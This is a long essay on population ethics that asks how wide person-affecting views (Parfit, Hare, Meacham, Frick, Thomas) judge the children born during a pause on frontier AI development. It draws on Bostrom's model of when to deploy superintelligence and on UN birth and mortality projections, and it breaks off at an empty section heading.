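# Wide person-affecting views and the children born during a pause on frontier AI

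## What wide views are, and why births during a pause matter to them

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people will exist. According to person-affecting views, one family of positions in this field, we may create people who would have good lives but don't have to, other things being equal. Wide person-affecting views add that if we are going to create one of two people, we must create the one who would be better off. Someone who holds a wide view therefore compares future people by the place they fill ("the children born in the 2030s") rather than by who they are.

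These views bear on a current policy question, whether to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for doing so, should that ever become necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A pause on frontier AI, meaning a deliberate halt or delay in building the most capable systems, could last for years, and people would go on having children throughout. Those children would grow up without whatever benefits superintelligent AI might have brought them, and would then live through its arrival. On a wide view they matter to the choice, but it is much less clear whether they count for or against a pause.

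### Neutrality about creating people

Discussions of person-affecting views usually start from a slogan that the philosopher Jan Narveson coined in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, turns the second half of the slogan into a principle about conduct. Where all else is equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives. If the options are to create Bobby, who would have a wonderful life, or to create nobody, then we may do either. Thornley defines person-affecting views as the views with this implication. (Derek Parfit, from whom the labels "narrow" and "wide" come, used "person-affecting" more broadly.)

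Much of the appeal of person-affecting views comes from the thought that a wrong act needs a victim. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, asks whether any particular person would have a complaint against an act from their own point of view. If you leave a stranger to drown, the stranger has a complaint. If you decline to create Eve, who would have had sixty happy years, she never exists to have one. But if you create Zeke, whose sixty years would contain nothing but suffering, he exists and has reason to object. So Pummer holds that we must not create miserable people, though we have no duty to create happy ones.

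Thornley also acknowledges the opposing consideration that the lives we decline to create could contain all the things that make our own lives valuable, such as joy and loving relationships. Many people feel drawn to both sides, and those drawn to only one disagree about which.

### The non-identity problem

Neutrality faces a problem when the choice is whom to create, rather than whether to create anyone. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) illustrates this with three imagined women.

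Ruth is pregnant. If she takes a painless treatment, her child will live to eighty. Otherwise, the child will have a disease that kills at forty. Refusing the treatment would be much worse for the child, and clearly wrong. Sarah is not pregnant, and any child she conceives will have the disease. The child's life would still be well worth living, and most people think Sarah may have the child. The hard case is Clare, whose child will die at forty if she conceives now, but who will conceive a child who lives to eighty if she waits two months.

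Most people think Clare ought to wait, but it is hard to say for whose sake. The child she would conceive now would have a good life. Waiting would not give that child another forty years, because a different child would exist instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Thornley identifies two claims that lead to the problem. The first is that existing can't be better for a person than not existing. The second is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. If both are true, we don't make things any better by choosing to have a child whose life would be wonderful instead of a different child whose life would be only just good.

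Parfit also explained why people overlook the problem. The phrase "her child" can refer to whoever ends up being Clare's child, much as "the tenant" can refer to whoever is renting the flat. In that sense, conceiving now would be worse for Clare's child, who would live to forty rather than eighty. But no particular person gets the extra forty years if she waits. Some philosophers have built on this reading. Thornley reports that Caspar Hare, for example, argues that the worse choice is wrong because it is worse for your child in this sense.

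Thornley uses a simpler case for definitions. We must create either Amy, whose life would be only just good (welfare level 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare level 100), but not both. Nobody else is affected.

A person-affecting view is narrow if it permits us to create Amy and wide if it requires us to create Bobby. A necessitarian view counts only the people who will exist whichever option we choose. Neither Amy nor Bobby is such a person, so on this view their welfare gives us no reason to choose one over the other, and we may create either. Necessitarian views are therefore narrow. They are also rather austere because, taken strictly, they leave out the suffering as well as the happiness of people whose existence depends on our choice.

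Thornley observes that narrow views have a growing number of defenders. David Boonin is one. As Parfit presents the argument, Boonin admits that it sounds implausible to excuse a woman who conceives a sick child when she could easily have conceived a healthy one, but he compares her to a rich person who doesn't give the small sum that would save a distant child's life. Most of us think it would be better to give but not wrong to refrain. Boonin finds it harder to accept that a society does nothing wrong if it picks a risky energy policy to live slightly better and, as a result, toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. Those people would not have existed under the safe policy, so the risky one is worse for none of them.

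Parfit thought it plainly wrong, and held that it makes no moral difference whether the bad effects of a policy are worse for anyone in particular. Other philosophers take a middle position, which Parfit called a Two-Tier View. They hold that bad effects that are worse for no one still give us moral reasons, but weaker ones than if the same people would otherwise have been better off. Pummer's own position is partly narrow and partly wide, since it can require us to bring about the people who would suffer less, but never requires us to bring about people merely because they would be happier.

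Wide views are disputed. Thornley lists Hare, Christopher Meacham, Johann Frick and the late Parfit as philosophers who have developed them, but argues that every person-affecting view, narrow or wide, has implications we should reject. Many people still find neutrality about creating people compelling and also think that Clare should wait. Anyone who accepts both is committed to some wide view, so it is fair to ask what such a view implies about a pause.

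### Why a pause changes who is born

Clare's case involves one family and a delay of two months. A policy can do the same thing to a whole population.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the standard account of why the timing of conception affects who is born. Sperm and egg cells don't survive for long, a different pair would very probably have made a different person, and a split-second delay is enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. Anything that changes when a couple has sex therefore probably changes which child they conceive. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

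Parfit stressed that effects like these also spread without fading, unlike ripples in a pool, because each different child lives a different life and so changes when other people conceive. Pummer imagines a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive and much better for the trillions who will live two or more centuries from now. Nobody who would exist in two centuries without the policy would exist with it.

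A pause on AI might last ten years rather than two centuries, but the argument should still work over that period because the two policies lead to such different worlds. In one, superintelligence has arrived and (if all went well) is remaking medicine and work, while in the other governments have held it back. Very few would-be parents would live through the same week in both. Babies already on the way are the same children under either policy, and so perhaps are some of those conceived in the first days after the decision. A few years on, hardly any of the children being born would be the same.

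So a child born in 2034, during a pause, could not correctly complain that an earlier arrival of superintelligence would have been better for her, because she would never have existed. On a narrow view, that settles the matter, provided her life is a good one. On a wide view, we still have to ask whether the children born in 2034 under one policy do better than the children born that year under the other, just as we asked about Clare's child.

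### Launching now or waiting

The choice itself has been given its clearest treatment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best for people to deploy AI that far exceeds human abilities, given that it might cure ageing and disease but might also kill us all.

This report treats the deployment of superintelligent AI, or "the launch", as a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone. Bostrom makes a similar simplification. He grants that deployment may be a gradual process with no identifiable moment of launch, but thinks that assuming a single moment makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and that the lessons should carry over. The launch risk is the probability that the launch kills everyone. It may fall over time as researchers learn how to make the systems safer.

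We can then launch now, at today's launch risk, or wait for a lower one. (Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, as Bostrom acknowledges, so "now" means without deliberate delay.) While we wait, by Bostrom's figure, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. A successful launch might have saved many of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in an operation now but may also die while waiting for a more skilful surgeon who may turn up later. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because a player could simply put the gun down.

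Bostrom concludes from a model of this trade-off that even a high launch risk is often worth accepting, and that any delay that helps is usually short. The model covers only people who exist today. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which he takes to concern existing people, from an impersonal one that extends to all possible future generations, and he leaves the impersonal one for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects to considering only existing people, partly because this leaves his own concern for future generations out of the analysis.

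The objection has force even for someone who doesn't hold an impersonal view. Bostrom's two perspectives leave out wide views, which are person-affecting because they imply no duty to create happy people, but which also take into account people who are not yet alive. The first of these people are the pause cohort, the children born between today and the end of a pause.

| Kind of view | Amy or Bobby? | People alive today | Pause cohort |
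|---|---|---|---|
| Necessitarian | Either | Count | Does not count |
| Other narrow views | Either | Count | Gives no reason for either policy, if the lives are good |
| Wide | Must be Bobby | Count | Counts, compared by place |

(Babies already on the way are an exception. Their identities are fixed, so it makes sense to group them with the living on all of these views. In a ten-year pause they would be less than a tenth of the cohort.)

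### Two first thoughts about the cohort

Counting these children may seem to favour caution. A girl born in 2031 could expect about seventy years of life even without superintelligence, and perhaps many centuries with it, so she has more to lose from a catastrophe than almost anyone alive now. Waiting adds little to her risk of dying, because the young seldom die of ordinary causes. Bostrom finds that, among existing people, the old and the sick have reason to want an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait longer. Adding many people younger than anyone now alive would therefore seem to shift the balance towards waiting.

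But these children also have long lives to gain. If we launch now and succeed, children born in 2031 will arrive in a world that already has the new medicine and is past the danger. If we pause for ten years, they will face the launch at about age five, with whatever risk remains. A failed launch in 2036 would kill all of them, whereas a failed launch today would kill none of them, because they have not been born yet.

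Whether that last point is any comfort depends on how we regard children who never exist because a catastrophe came first. Their absence counts as a loss in the case for caution, but not in the strongest form of the case for speed. Wide views differ over Narveson's slogan, so the slogan alone does not settle the question in favour of speed, and most of the answer depends on which wide view we accept.

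Working out what a wide view implies about a pause therefore takes several steps:

1. Choose a version of the view, and in particular decide whether a birth that an early catastrophe prevents is a loss.
2. Count the children, and check that their number would be about the same with a pause as after a successful early launch. Comparing people place by place is only straightforward if the places match.
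3. Set figures for the launch risk, for how quickly safety work lowers it, for ordinary mortality, and for how much a successful launch would add to people's lives.
4. Do the sum for a pause of ten years.
5. Vary the length of the pause and the number of later generations that count.
6. Suppose that the decision comes up again every year, with new children alive each time, and ask whether to renew the pause.
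7. Test the result against other ways of weighting people's interests, and against the critics.

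## Choosing a version of the wide view

On any wide view, if we are going to create either Amy or Bobby, it has to be Bobby. Wide views differ about a catastrophe that prevents both births. On an existence-counting wide view, the prevented births are a loss, because a good life benefits whoever lives it. On an existence-neutral wide view, they are not a loss, because we compare future people by the place they fill only when somebody fills that place under both options.

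The philosophers who developed wide views mostly wanted to get cases like Clare's right, and they seldom classify their views in these terms. But each philosopher's explanation of why Clare should wait largely determines what they must think about prevented births.

### Parfit: existence as a benefit

Parfit believes that being created can benefit a person. Many people disagree because they think you benefit from something only if you would have been worse off without it, and if you had never existed, there would have been no you to be worse off. Parfit rejects the first of these claims. He argues that friendship is good for us in itself, whatever the alternative, and that a happy life can be good in the same way for the person who lives it. Following Jeff McMahan, he calls this an existential benefit.

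Parfit's best argument for such benefits concerns suffering. If Sam exists, he will suffer for fifty years. Most of us think that coming into existence would be bad for Sam, even though, if he never existed, there would be no Sam for whom that was better. If a life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than the alternative, it is hard to see why a life can't be good for someone without being better. Parfit concedes that one might plausibly hold that harms and benefits are both comparative, but he thinks nobody can plausibly hold that only benefits are.

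By Parfit's Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. The child Clare would conceive now would get the benefit of forty years of life, and the child she could have later would get eighty, so conceiving now would be in one way worse.

The principle also applies to extinction. Parfit imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, by a method that leaves us unable to have children. Everybody chooses the long life, and human history ends when we die. Parfit thinks this would be very much worse even though nobody is worse off, because our long lives would benefit us far less than humanity's survival would benefit the many people who could have followed. So on his view, prevented births are losses.

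Parfit's view is less clearly person-affecting in the sense used here, though Thornley has some reason to count it as one. The Wide Principle ranks outcomes, and Parfit allows that the act with the best outcome is sometimes not the right one. If Jack is seventy and about to die, Parfit says, we might plausibly think we ought to give him one more year rather than arrange for some future person to live twenty years longer, even though the second outcome would be better. So someone could accept Parfit's ranking but deny that it creates any duty to have children.

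But Parfit also claims, in his argument with Boonin, that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would be worse for nobody, would violate nobody's rights and would have no other moral flaw. Consider a choice between creating Bobby and creating no one, where neither option burdens anyone. By the Wide Principle, not creating Bobby makes things go much worse, and creating him wrongs nobody. It seems to follow that we must create him, which person-affecting views deny. Anyone who wants an existence-counting view that is also person-affecting therefore has to accept Parfit's ranking of outcomes but not this claim about wrongness. The ranking can still identify the policy with the better prospects, but that alone does not show that we must choose it.

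### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit had considered a wide principle in the 1980s and given it up because it seemed to lead to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. If the total benefit is what matters, enough tiny benefits will outweigh any number of large ones.

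By 2017 Parfit thought he had found a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. His Wide Dual Principle counts both the total benefit to people and the benefit to each person. A hundred billion people at welfare level 1 would together receive a hundred times the benefit of a million people at level 1,000, but each would receive only a thousandth as much. Parfit thought the difference per person could plausibly matter more than the difference in total.

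Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, shows that the escape fails if we keep adding people. With ten trillion people at level 1, the total is ten thousand times larger, but the lives are still only a thousand times worse. Parfit had said that much greater benefits to all outweigh slightly greater benefits to each, and that much greater benefits to each outweigh slightly greater benefits to all. Masny argues that "much" and "slightly" are best understood by comparing the two ratios. A tenfold difference between the ratios is enough to give Parfit's verdict on the hundred billion, so it is also enough to make the outcome with ten trillion people better.

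Masny tries three repairs. The first always puts the benefit to each person ahead of the total benefit, which implies that one person at level 80 is better than a million people at level 79. That is hard to believe. The second only gives more weight to the benefit to each person, so the repugnant conclusion still follows with a larger population. The third is a cap, so that no total, however large, can make up for lives more than ten times worse. Compare a thousand people at level 100, a million at level 10 and a billion at level 1. Each step multiplies the total by a hundred and divides the quality of the lives by ten, which is within the cap, so each step is an improvement. But lives in the last population are a hundred times worse than in the first, so the cap rules out ranking the last above the first. Parfit can't accept this result, because he insisted that "better than" is transitive.

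Masny doesn't think this objection defeats the principle. It takes far more barely good lives to outweigh the million excellent ones than it would if only the total mattered (ten trillion rather than a little over a billion), and the principle does at least take account of how good each life is. The objection also matters little for a choice about a few decades of births. When two populations are the same size and neither has any inequality within it, the one with the greater total always has the greater benefit to each person too.

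### Hare and Meacham: comparing whoever fills the place

Hare still holds that a wrong act must be worse for someone, but he loosens who can count as that someone. In his example, which Harney (2023) sets out at length in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, Mary, like Clare, can conceive now or wait and have a different, healthier child. Conceiving now is worse for "her child" in the *de dicto* sense, which covers whoever she ends up having. Hare says in his summary of the paper that what would have happened to the person in your position sometimes matters, even if that person never exists.

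To show that we already care about *de dicto* comparisons, Hare describes a safety officer who writes rules for drivers. New rules change who has accidents, but the officer should still ask how accident victims will fare, whoever they turn out to be. Harney reports two replies from Boonin. First, a crash victim would have been better off without the crash, but Mary's child would not have been better off never existing. Second, we can explain the officer's job without *de dicto* comparisons, since good rules reduce the total harm that crashes do to particular people. The example probably doesn't support Hare's claim.

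Harney's own, broader objection is that a "child" who could turn out to be either of two people is a set of possible people, and nothing is good or bad for a set. Harney therefore calls such views pseudo person-affecting.

He also objects that they overlook real losses to particular people, as one of Parfit's cases illustrates. In one outcome, Tom lives to sixty and Dick to eighty. In another, Tom lives to eighty and Harry to sixty, and Dick never exists. The first outcome is worse for Tom, and it is better for nobody if existing can't be better for someone than not existing. But if we compare people by place, the two outcomes are equally good.

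Parfit uses the case to argue that level is the right answer. He adds a third outcome, in which Dick lives to sixty and Harry to eighty. If Tom's loss makes the first outcome worse than the second, then by the same reasoning Harry's loss makes the second worse than the third, and Dick's loss makes the third worse than the first. The ranking is then circular. That seems a good reason to accept the drawback Harney identifies, at least when ranking outcomes, though it doesn't show that the drawback isn't real.

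Hare's view seems existence-neutral about births that never happen. If a catastrophe leaves Mary childless, nobody fits the description "her child", so there is nothing to compare. Harney objects that this neutrality extends to miserable lives. Ivy would have a wretched life and would take nobody else's place. A view that only compares people who fill the same place gives no reason against creating her, so Hare would need an extra principle to rule it out. Harney also points out that Hare supposes in one passage that Mary's actual child is better off existing than not. If Hare meant this as more than a concession for the sake of argument, his view would be existence-counting.

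In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham compares options by the total harm each does to the people who exist under it, and chooses an option with the least. A person's peak is the highest welfare they get under any available option, counting non-existence as zero. An option harms a person who exists under it by the amount their welfare falls short of their peak.

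The verdict then depends on who counts as the same person. Parfit described a girl of fourteen who can have a child now, with welfare 5, or wait until she is twenty-one and have a child with welfare 10. If these are two different children, whichever child she has is as well off as that child could have been, and she may choose either option. If we pair the children and treat them as one person, having a child now does five units of harm.

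Meacham pairs them by borrowing from David Lewis's theory of counterparts, on which a claim about what could have happened to you is a claim about someone suitably like you in another possible world. For Lewis, who is suitably like you depends on the context of the conversation. Meacham doesn't want the girl's duties to vary with the conversation, so he proposes a fixed way of pairing people for moral purposes (his "saturating counterpart relations").

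Only people who exist under an option can suffer harm under it, so this is not an existence-counting view, even though it scores non-existence as zero. A happy person who exists under the first option but not the second adds no harm to either, while a person at −5 adds five units of harm to the option that creates them. The view is existence-neutral and avoids Harney's problem about Ivy.

It has a stranger problem. Suppose we can create nobody, or Amy at 99 and Bobby at 100, or Amy at 100 and Bobby at 99. Creating the pair always leaves one of them a unit worse off than they could have been, while creating nobody harms no one, so on this view we must create nobody. Thornley observes that people in early pregnancy with twins are in roughly this position, since any way of dividing their time and money leaves at least one twin worse off than that twin could have been. In a version that Meacham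 himself gives for whole futures, an empty future ranks above both a future with three people at levels 1, 2 and 3 and a future with three people at level 2 each.

The problem arises because a shortfall counts against creating someone, while the rest of a good life counts for nothing. The pairing doesn't cause it, since the arithmetic is the same if the same three people exist in both populated futures. The problem requires at least two ways of populating the future and a separate option of leaving it empty, so it doesn't arise in a choice between only two policies.

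### Frick: reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, blames much of the difficulty on treating well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always a gain. He proposes instead that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. Similarly, if you promise to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help, but you have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept.

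This explains neutrality about happy people. It doesn't yet give Clare a reason to wait, because she could do well by whichever child she has. Frick therefore adds what he calls a selection requirement, which is roughly that someone who is going to create one person or another should choose the one whose life will go better. Frick develops the account in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), again aiming to fit neutrality and the non-identity problem together.

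Of the versions discussed here, Frick's is the most plainly existence-neutral, and he gives a good everyday reason for neutrality, which comes from the philosopher John Broome. When safer roads save lives, the people saved go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined well-being will generally be much greater than their own. Counting all of that well-being would transform the value of road safety, but in practice we ignore it.

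Two qualifications matter for prevented births. Frick mentions that one could limit neutrality to a range, so that creating someone is neutral unless their life would be better than some upper bound, in which case there is a reason to create them. He concentrates on the unlimited version but says his defence could be adapted. Someone who accepted the limited version and expected people to live for many centuries might then count the loss of those lives but not the loss of ordinary ones. Frick also argues that neutrality is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival, and one of his arguments appeals to the value of humanity itself. That would still be a reason against extinction, but not a reason on behalf of the unborn, and any calculation would have to count it separately.

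Critics have concentrated on Frick's explanation. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than its predecessors but criticise its central principle about conditional reasons. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a forum essay, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern the people in them. If such criticisms succeed, Frick's verdicts lose their best support, but they could still be right, and one can state a rule that gives such verdicts while leaving the explanation open.

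### Thomas's rule

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, does roughly this. He complains that almost no theories in this area are precise enough to use in an economic model, and that none covers risk in much depth. (Meacham, for example, assumes that every option has a known outcome.) In a talk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Thomas set out a rule he called "wide, hard" for choosing between two options. When there is no uncertainty, the rule is as follows.

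1. Find the necessary people, who exist under both options. Work out how much better or worse off they are, in total, under the first option than under the second.
2. Everyone else is contingent, which means that they exist under only one option. Count the contingent people on each side. If one side has more, the difference is the excess number. No particular people are the excess ones.
3. On the larger side, divide the contingent people's total welfare between the excess number and the rest. Thomas says only that there is a natural way to do this, and equal shares per head seems to be what he means.
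4. Compare the share that belongs to the rest with the total welfare of the contingent people on the smaller side.
5. Look at the share that belongs to the excess number. If it is negative, count it against the larger side. If it is positive, ignore it.
6. Add the results of steps 1, 4 and 5, and choose the option they favour.

In symbols, let A be the option with at least as many people. Write N for the total welfare of the necessary people, n for the number of contingent people, W for their total welfare, and w for their average welfare, with a subscript for the option. The score for A over B is

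(N_A − N_B) + (n_B × w_A − W_B) + min(0, (n_A − n_B) × w_A).

We ought to choose A if this is positive and B if it is negative. If it is zero, we may choose either.

In this example, at most three people exist at once, and we measure welfare in years of life. Under option A, Ann lives to 45, Ben to 90 and Cal to 70. Under option B, Ann lives to 50 and Dot to 60. Ann is the only necessary person, and she lives 5 years less under A. Ben and Cal average 80 years. We count one of them as taking Dot's place, which is a gain of 20. The other is in excess and has a good life, so we ignore that person's 80 years. A's score is −5 + 20 = 15, so we ought to choose A.

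If Dot instead lives to 78, the gain in her place falls to 2 and the score is −3, so we ought to choose B, even though A contains 205 years of life and B only 128.

Averaging across the excess people can also keep a bad life from ruling out the creation of good ones. Thomas considers a case in which we can create three people together: Eve and Cain, whose lives would be good, and Abel, whose life would be slightly bad. If Abel's bad life counted and the good ones didn't, we would have to create none of them. By the same reasoning, we would have to bring about our own extinction, since any future generation will include some people with bad lives. Under the rule, the three lives are good on average, so we may create them or not.

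### Hard and soft versions

On a hard view, good new lives can never justify a loss to people who exist anyway. In Thomas's illustration, Adam can live alone at welfare level 10, or live at level 9 alongside Eve, Cain and Abel, who all have good lives. A hard view requires the outcome in which Adam lives alone, while a soft view permits either.

The soft view relies on Joshua Gert's distinction, which Thomas adopts, between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that merely justify doing it. Eve's happiness might not require us to create her, but it might justify creating her even if that makes Adam somewhat worse off. Pummer likewise treats the happiness in a possible life as a permitting reason to create it. Thomas notes a reason to favour the soft view. If Eve's and Cain's good lives can justify creating Abel with a bad one, perhaps they can also justify taking a point of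 welfare from Adam.

Thomas thinks that wide, hard views are probably the most popular type. They are also easier to calculate with. As the odds of a gamble change, a hard view switches from one option to the other at a single point, whereas a soft view will usually have a band of odds within which either option is permissible. (Thomas's hard versions belong to his working paper, and for most other matters he refers readers to the version later published in a journal.)

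### Adding risk

When outcomes are uncertain, Thomas's rule keeps the same form. We replace the number of people with the expected number, and total welfare with expected total welfare.

He derives this from three principles, each of which identifies choices that we ought to treat alike:

- Personwise Supervenience: for each person, all that matters is how likely each pair of fates is, where a pair is what they would get under one option and what they would get under the other. We can move a pair from heads to tails without changing what we ought to do.
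- Statewise Supervenience: within each possible state of the world, all that matters is how many people have each pair of fates. Who they are makes no difference.
- Scale Invariance: a choice that involves more people with the same pattern of interests is no different from the smaller one.

Together these principles imply what Thomas calls the Supervenience Theorem. What a theory implies about every choice without risk determines what it must imply about every choice with risk. Someone who maximises total welfare when outcomes are certain must maximise expected total welfare when they aren't. Someone who maximises average welfare must maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which differs from the expected average. Suppose a fair coin toss gives us one person at level 100 on heads and three people at level 20 on tails. The expected average is 60. The expected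 total is 80 and the expected number is 2, so the figure to maximise is 40.

The principles also guide choices between people who would exist in different states of the world. Suppose that we will toss a coin. Under option A, Ben exists and lives to 90 if it lands heads, and nobody exists if it lands tails. Under option B, Dot exists and lives to 60 if it lands tails, and nobody exists if it lands heads. Personwise Supervenience lets us move Dot from tails to heads. Heads then offers a choice between Ben and Dot, which has the same structure as the choice between Amy and Bobby, and nobody exists on tails under either option. So we ought to choose A. The expected-number rule gives the same answer directly, because each option contains half an expected person, but A gives Ben 45 expected years of life and B gives Dot only 30. Someone who applied the riskless rule to heads and tails separately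 would conclude that either option is fine, because Ben and Dot are never alternatives in the same state and each would count as an excess person with a good life.

In a comment on Pablo's (2019) forum post, *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, MichaelStJules argues that egalitarians have grounds to reject each of the paper's principles. For example, a coin toss might decide which of Adam and Eve does well, or it might decide whether both do well or neither does. Personwise Supervenience treats these arrangements alike because each person has the same chances in both, though only the first leads to inequality. The commenter also acknowledges that by rejecting the principle, we would seem to override what each person would want for themselves.

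The thorniest difficulty, by Thomas's own account, concerns choices with three or more options. The rule compares options in pairs, and the comparisons can go round in a circle, as they did with Tom, Dick and Harry. Thomas suggests borrowing methods that voting theorists use when a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On the same forum post another commenter, Stijn, offers a case in which this goes badly:

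| | First person | Another thousand people |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | Don't exist |
| Option 2 | 400 | 0 each |
| Option 3 | −100 | 1 each |

Option 2 beats option 1 by 300, and option 3 beats option 2 by 500. Option 1 beats option 3 by only 200, because the thousand good lives are excess and don't count. The voting methods that Stijn considers drop the weakest of these three results, so option 3 wins. The first person then has a life worse than nothing so that a thousand others can have lives barely worth living. If nobody else had been created, the first person would have been at 100. MichaelStJules notes that this happens only if option 2 is really available. It doesn't affect choices between two options, which are the only ones Thomas's talk covers.

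### Which versions count a prevented birth

| Version | Why Clare should wait | Is a prevented good life a loss? | Doubts about the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | The later child benefits more | Yes | May imply a duty to create happy people, in which case it isn't person-affecting |
| Hare | Waiting is better for "her child", whoever that is | Apparently not | One passage treats existing as better than not existing |
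| Meacham | The earlier child falls short of the later one | No | Scores non-existence as zero, but only for people who do exist |
| Frick | Anyone creating a person should choose the better-off one | No | A limited version would count very good lives; humanity's survival may matter separately |
| Thomas (wide, hard) | The later child does better in the same place | No | A soft version lets such lives excuse a cost |

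The Two-Tier View is an intermediate position. It gives existential benefits less weight than ordinary ones, so a prevented birth would count as a loss, but at a discount. Parfit objects that this brings back the circular ranking of the three outcomes, because Tom's twenty extra years would outweigh the same twenty years gained by having Dick exist instead of Harry, and so on around the circle. The view also doesn't determine how large the discount should be.

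It makes sense to calculate with one rule from each side. Thomas's rule can represent the existence-neutral views because it is the only one of them that includes a treatment of risk. The part of Parfit's principle that adds up benefits can represent the existence-counting views. By Thomas's theorem, this part becomes expected total welfare when there is risk.

A case with three people shows how much the rules can differ. Ann is alive and has two options. If she takes the safe one, she lives to 50 and has a daughter, Dot, who lives to 60. The other is a gamble with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, Ann lives to 90 and has a son, Ben, who also lives to 90. If it fails, she dies at 30 without children.

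On the existence-counting rule, the safe option contains 50 + 60 = 110 years. Under the gamble, Ann can expect 60 years, and Ben's even chance of 90 years adds 45. That makes 105, so the safe option is better by 5 years.

On Thomas's rule, Ann gains 10 years from the gamble. The gamble contains half an expected child and the safe option contains a whole one, so half of Dot's place is excess, and we ignore the 30 years that belong to it. We then compare Ben's 45 expected years with Dot's remaining 30, which gives a gain of 15. In total, the gamble is better by 25 years, so Ann ought to take it.

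On a soft version, the 30 years of new life we ignored can still justify Ann's playing safe. If a year of new life can justify giving up a year of someone else's, 30 years are enough to justify giving up 25, so she may choose either option.

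## Counting the children and checking that their number is fixed

To apply either rule to a pause, we need to know how many children would be born during it, and whether about as many would be born in the same years if superintelligence arrived early and all went well. The first is easy to estimate, because births are fairly predictable a decade ahead. The second is harder. If an early launch failed, the two numbers would plainly differ.

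### How many children

The standard source is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition. In 2024 the world had 8.2 billion people, life expectancy at birth was 73.3 years, and women were having 2.25 children on average. Statistics Times' *World population*, which uses the UN's projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, so it should be about 8.33 billion by the end of the year. Half of these people are younger than about 31.

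Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives the UN's year-by-year projections, in which births rise slightly from 132.6 million in 2027 to 134.9 million in 2036. On these figures, about 133 million children would be born during a one-year pause starting now, equal to 1.6% of the number of people alive today. For a ten-year pause, the total would be 1.34 billion, or 16%.

On the same projections, almost 700 million people would die during those ten years, including over 40 million children born since the pause began. If the launch came at the end of 2036, about 1.29 billion members of the cohort would be alive, or one in seven of the world's 9 billion people.

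The cohort is larger relative to everyone now alive if we count remaining years of life instead of people. At today's death rates, a newborn can expect about 74 years, while the average for everyone now alive is roughly 45. Small children have about 70 years left, and people over eighty have fewer than ten. These figures exclude any years that superintelligence might add.

| | People | Ordinary life-years ahead |
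|---|---|---|
| Alive today | 8.33 billion | 375 billion |
| Cohort of a one-year pause, from birth | 0.13 billion | 10 billion |
| Cohort of a ten-year pause, from birth | 1.34 billion | 99 billion |
| Alive today and still alive at the end of 2036 | 7.7 billion | 295 billion |
| Ten-year cohort, alive at the end of 2036 | 1.29 billion | 92 billion |

The average of 45 years is an estimate, but the comparison isn't very sensitive to it. With an average of 40, the ten-year cohort has 30% as many years ahead of it as the people alive today, and with an average of 50 it has 24%.

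At a launch in 2036, then, the cohort would be a seventh of the people but would have nearly a quarter of the ordinary years still to come. The quarter is more relevant if we think the stakes are mainly the ordinary years people would lose in a catastrophe, and the seventh is more relevant if they are mainly the extra centuries a success might bring, provided everybody would get about the same number of them.

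### Where they will be born

Most of these children will be born in sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia, far from any AI lab. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) puts 31% of the births in 2024 in sub-Saharan Africa, 28% in Southern Asia and only 8% in Europe and Northern America. INED's *All countries*, a table of 2026 estimates from France's institute for demographic research, gives a birth rate of 30 per thousand people in Africa, 13.3 in Asia and 8.3 in Europe. Life expectancy is 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe. Weighting life expectancy by place of birth lowers it from 74 years to about 72, which reduces the ten-year cohort's total from 99 billion life-years to about 96 billion.

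Many of the children will die young. According to UNICEF, 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, and 2.3 million of them were newborns. As a rough estimate from dividing each region's deaths by its births, about one child in 14 dies before the age of five in sub-Saharan Africa, one in 30 in Southern Asia and one in 200 in Europe and Northern America. The world's under-five death rate fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since.

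At the 2024 rate, 3.7% of 1.34 billion children, or 49 million, would die before the age of five. The estimate for the cohort is lower, at something over 40 million deaths, because some of the 49 million would die after the pause ends and the rate should keep declining slowly.

Most of these deaths are already preventable without a superintelligence, which is a reason not to attribute all of them to waiting. UNICEF projects 27.3 million under-five deaths by 2030 if current trends continue, and 9.9 million if every country reached the average death rate of high-income countries. So about two-thirds of the deaths would happen because children don't get medicine and care that rich countries already have. Launching a superintelligence early might prevent these deaths too, but it would have to get treatments to the children as well as invent them.

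### Which children are the same under either policy

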